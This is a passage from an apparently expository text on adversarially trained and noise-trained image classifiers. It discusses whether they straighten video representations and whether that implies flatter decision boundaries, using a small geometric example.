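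The relation also fails for other kinds of models. Networks that resist image corruptions did not straighten the videos, and Sun found their boundaries only slightly flatter than usual. Adversarially trained segmentation networks, which label every pixel, made the videos more curved than the input. VOneNet, whose first layer imitates the early visual system, is reportedly harder to attack than a standard network, but the version tested here did not straighten videos by its final layers. Harrington and colleagues infer that adversarial training, rather than robustness itself, causes the straightening.

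Networks can learn to straighten videos without adversarial examples. Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks*, found that the noise-trained networks used for randomised smoothing also do this. Sun found that the same type of network has a flatter boundary, so noise and adversarial training may both make networks less sensitive to fine detail that changes erratically between frames.

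That change need not involve the curvature of the boundary. Suppose a video's path runs through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), turning 90 degrees. A layer that divides the second coordinate by ten reduces the turn to about 11 degrees. This layer is linear, so if a linear classifier follows it, the decision boundary in the input space is flat before and after the change. The layer straightens the path by making the network respond less to one direction, which can move the boundary farther away or turn it.

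The straightness results therefore support the view that L2 and L-infinity training have a common effect on how image classifiers represent natural changes, but they do not show that both make the decision boundary flatter. The work on weights and on boundary pieces does not test for a common effect, because neither line of work compares the two norms. Both do show that "flat" has no definite meaning until one specifies the surface and the distance over which flatness is measured.
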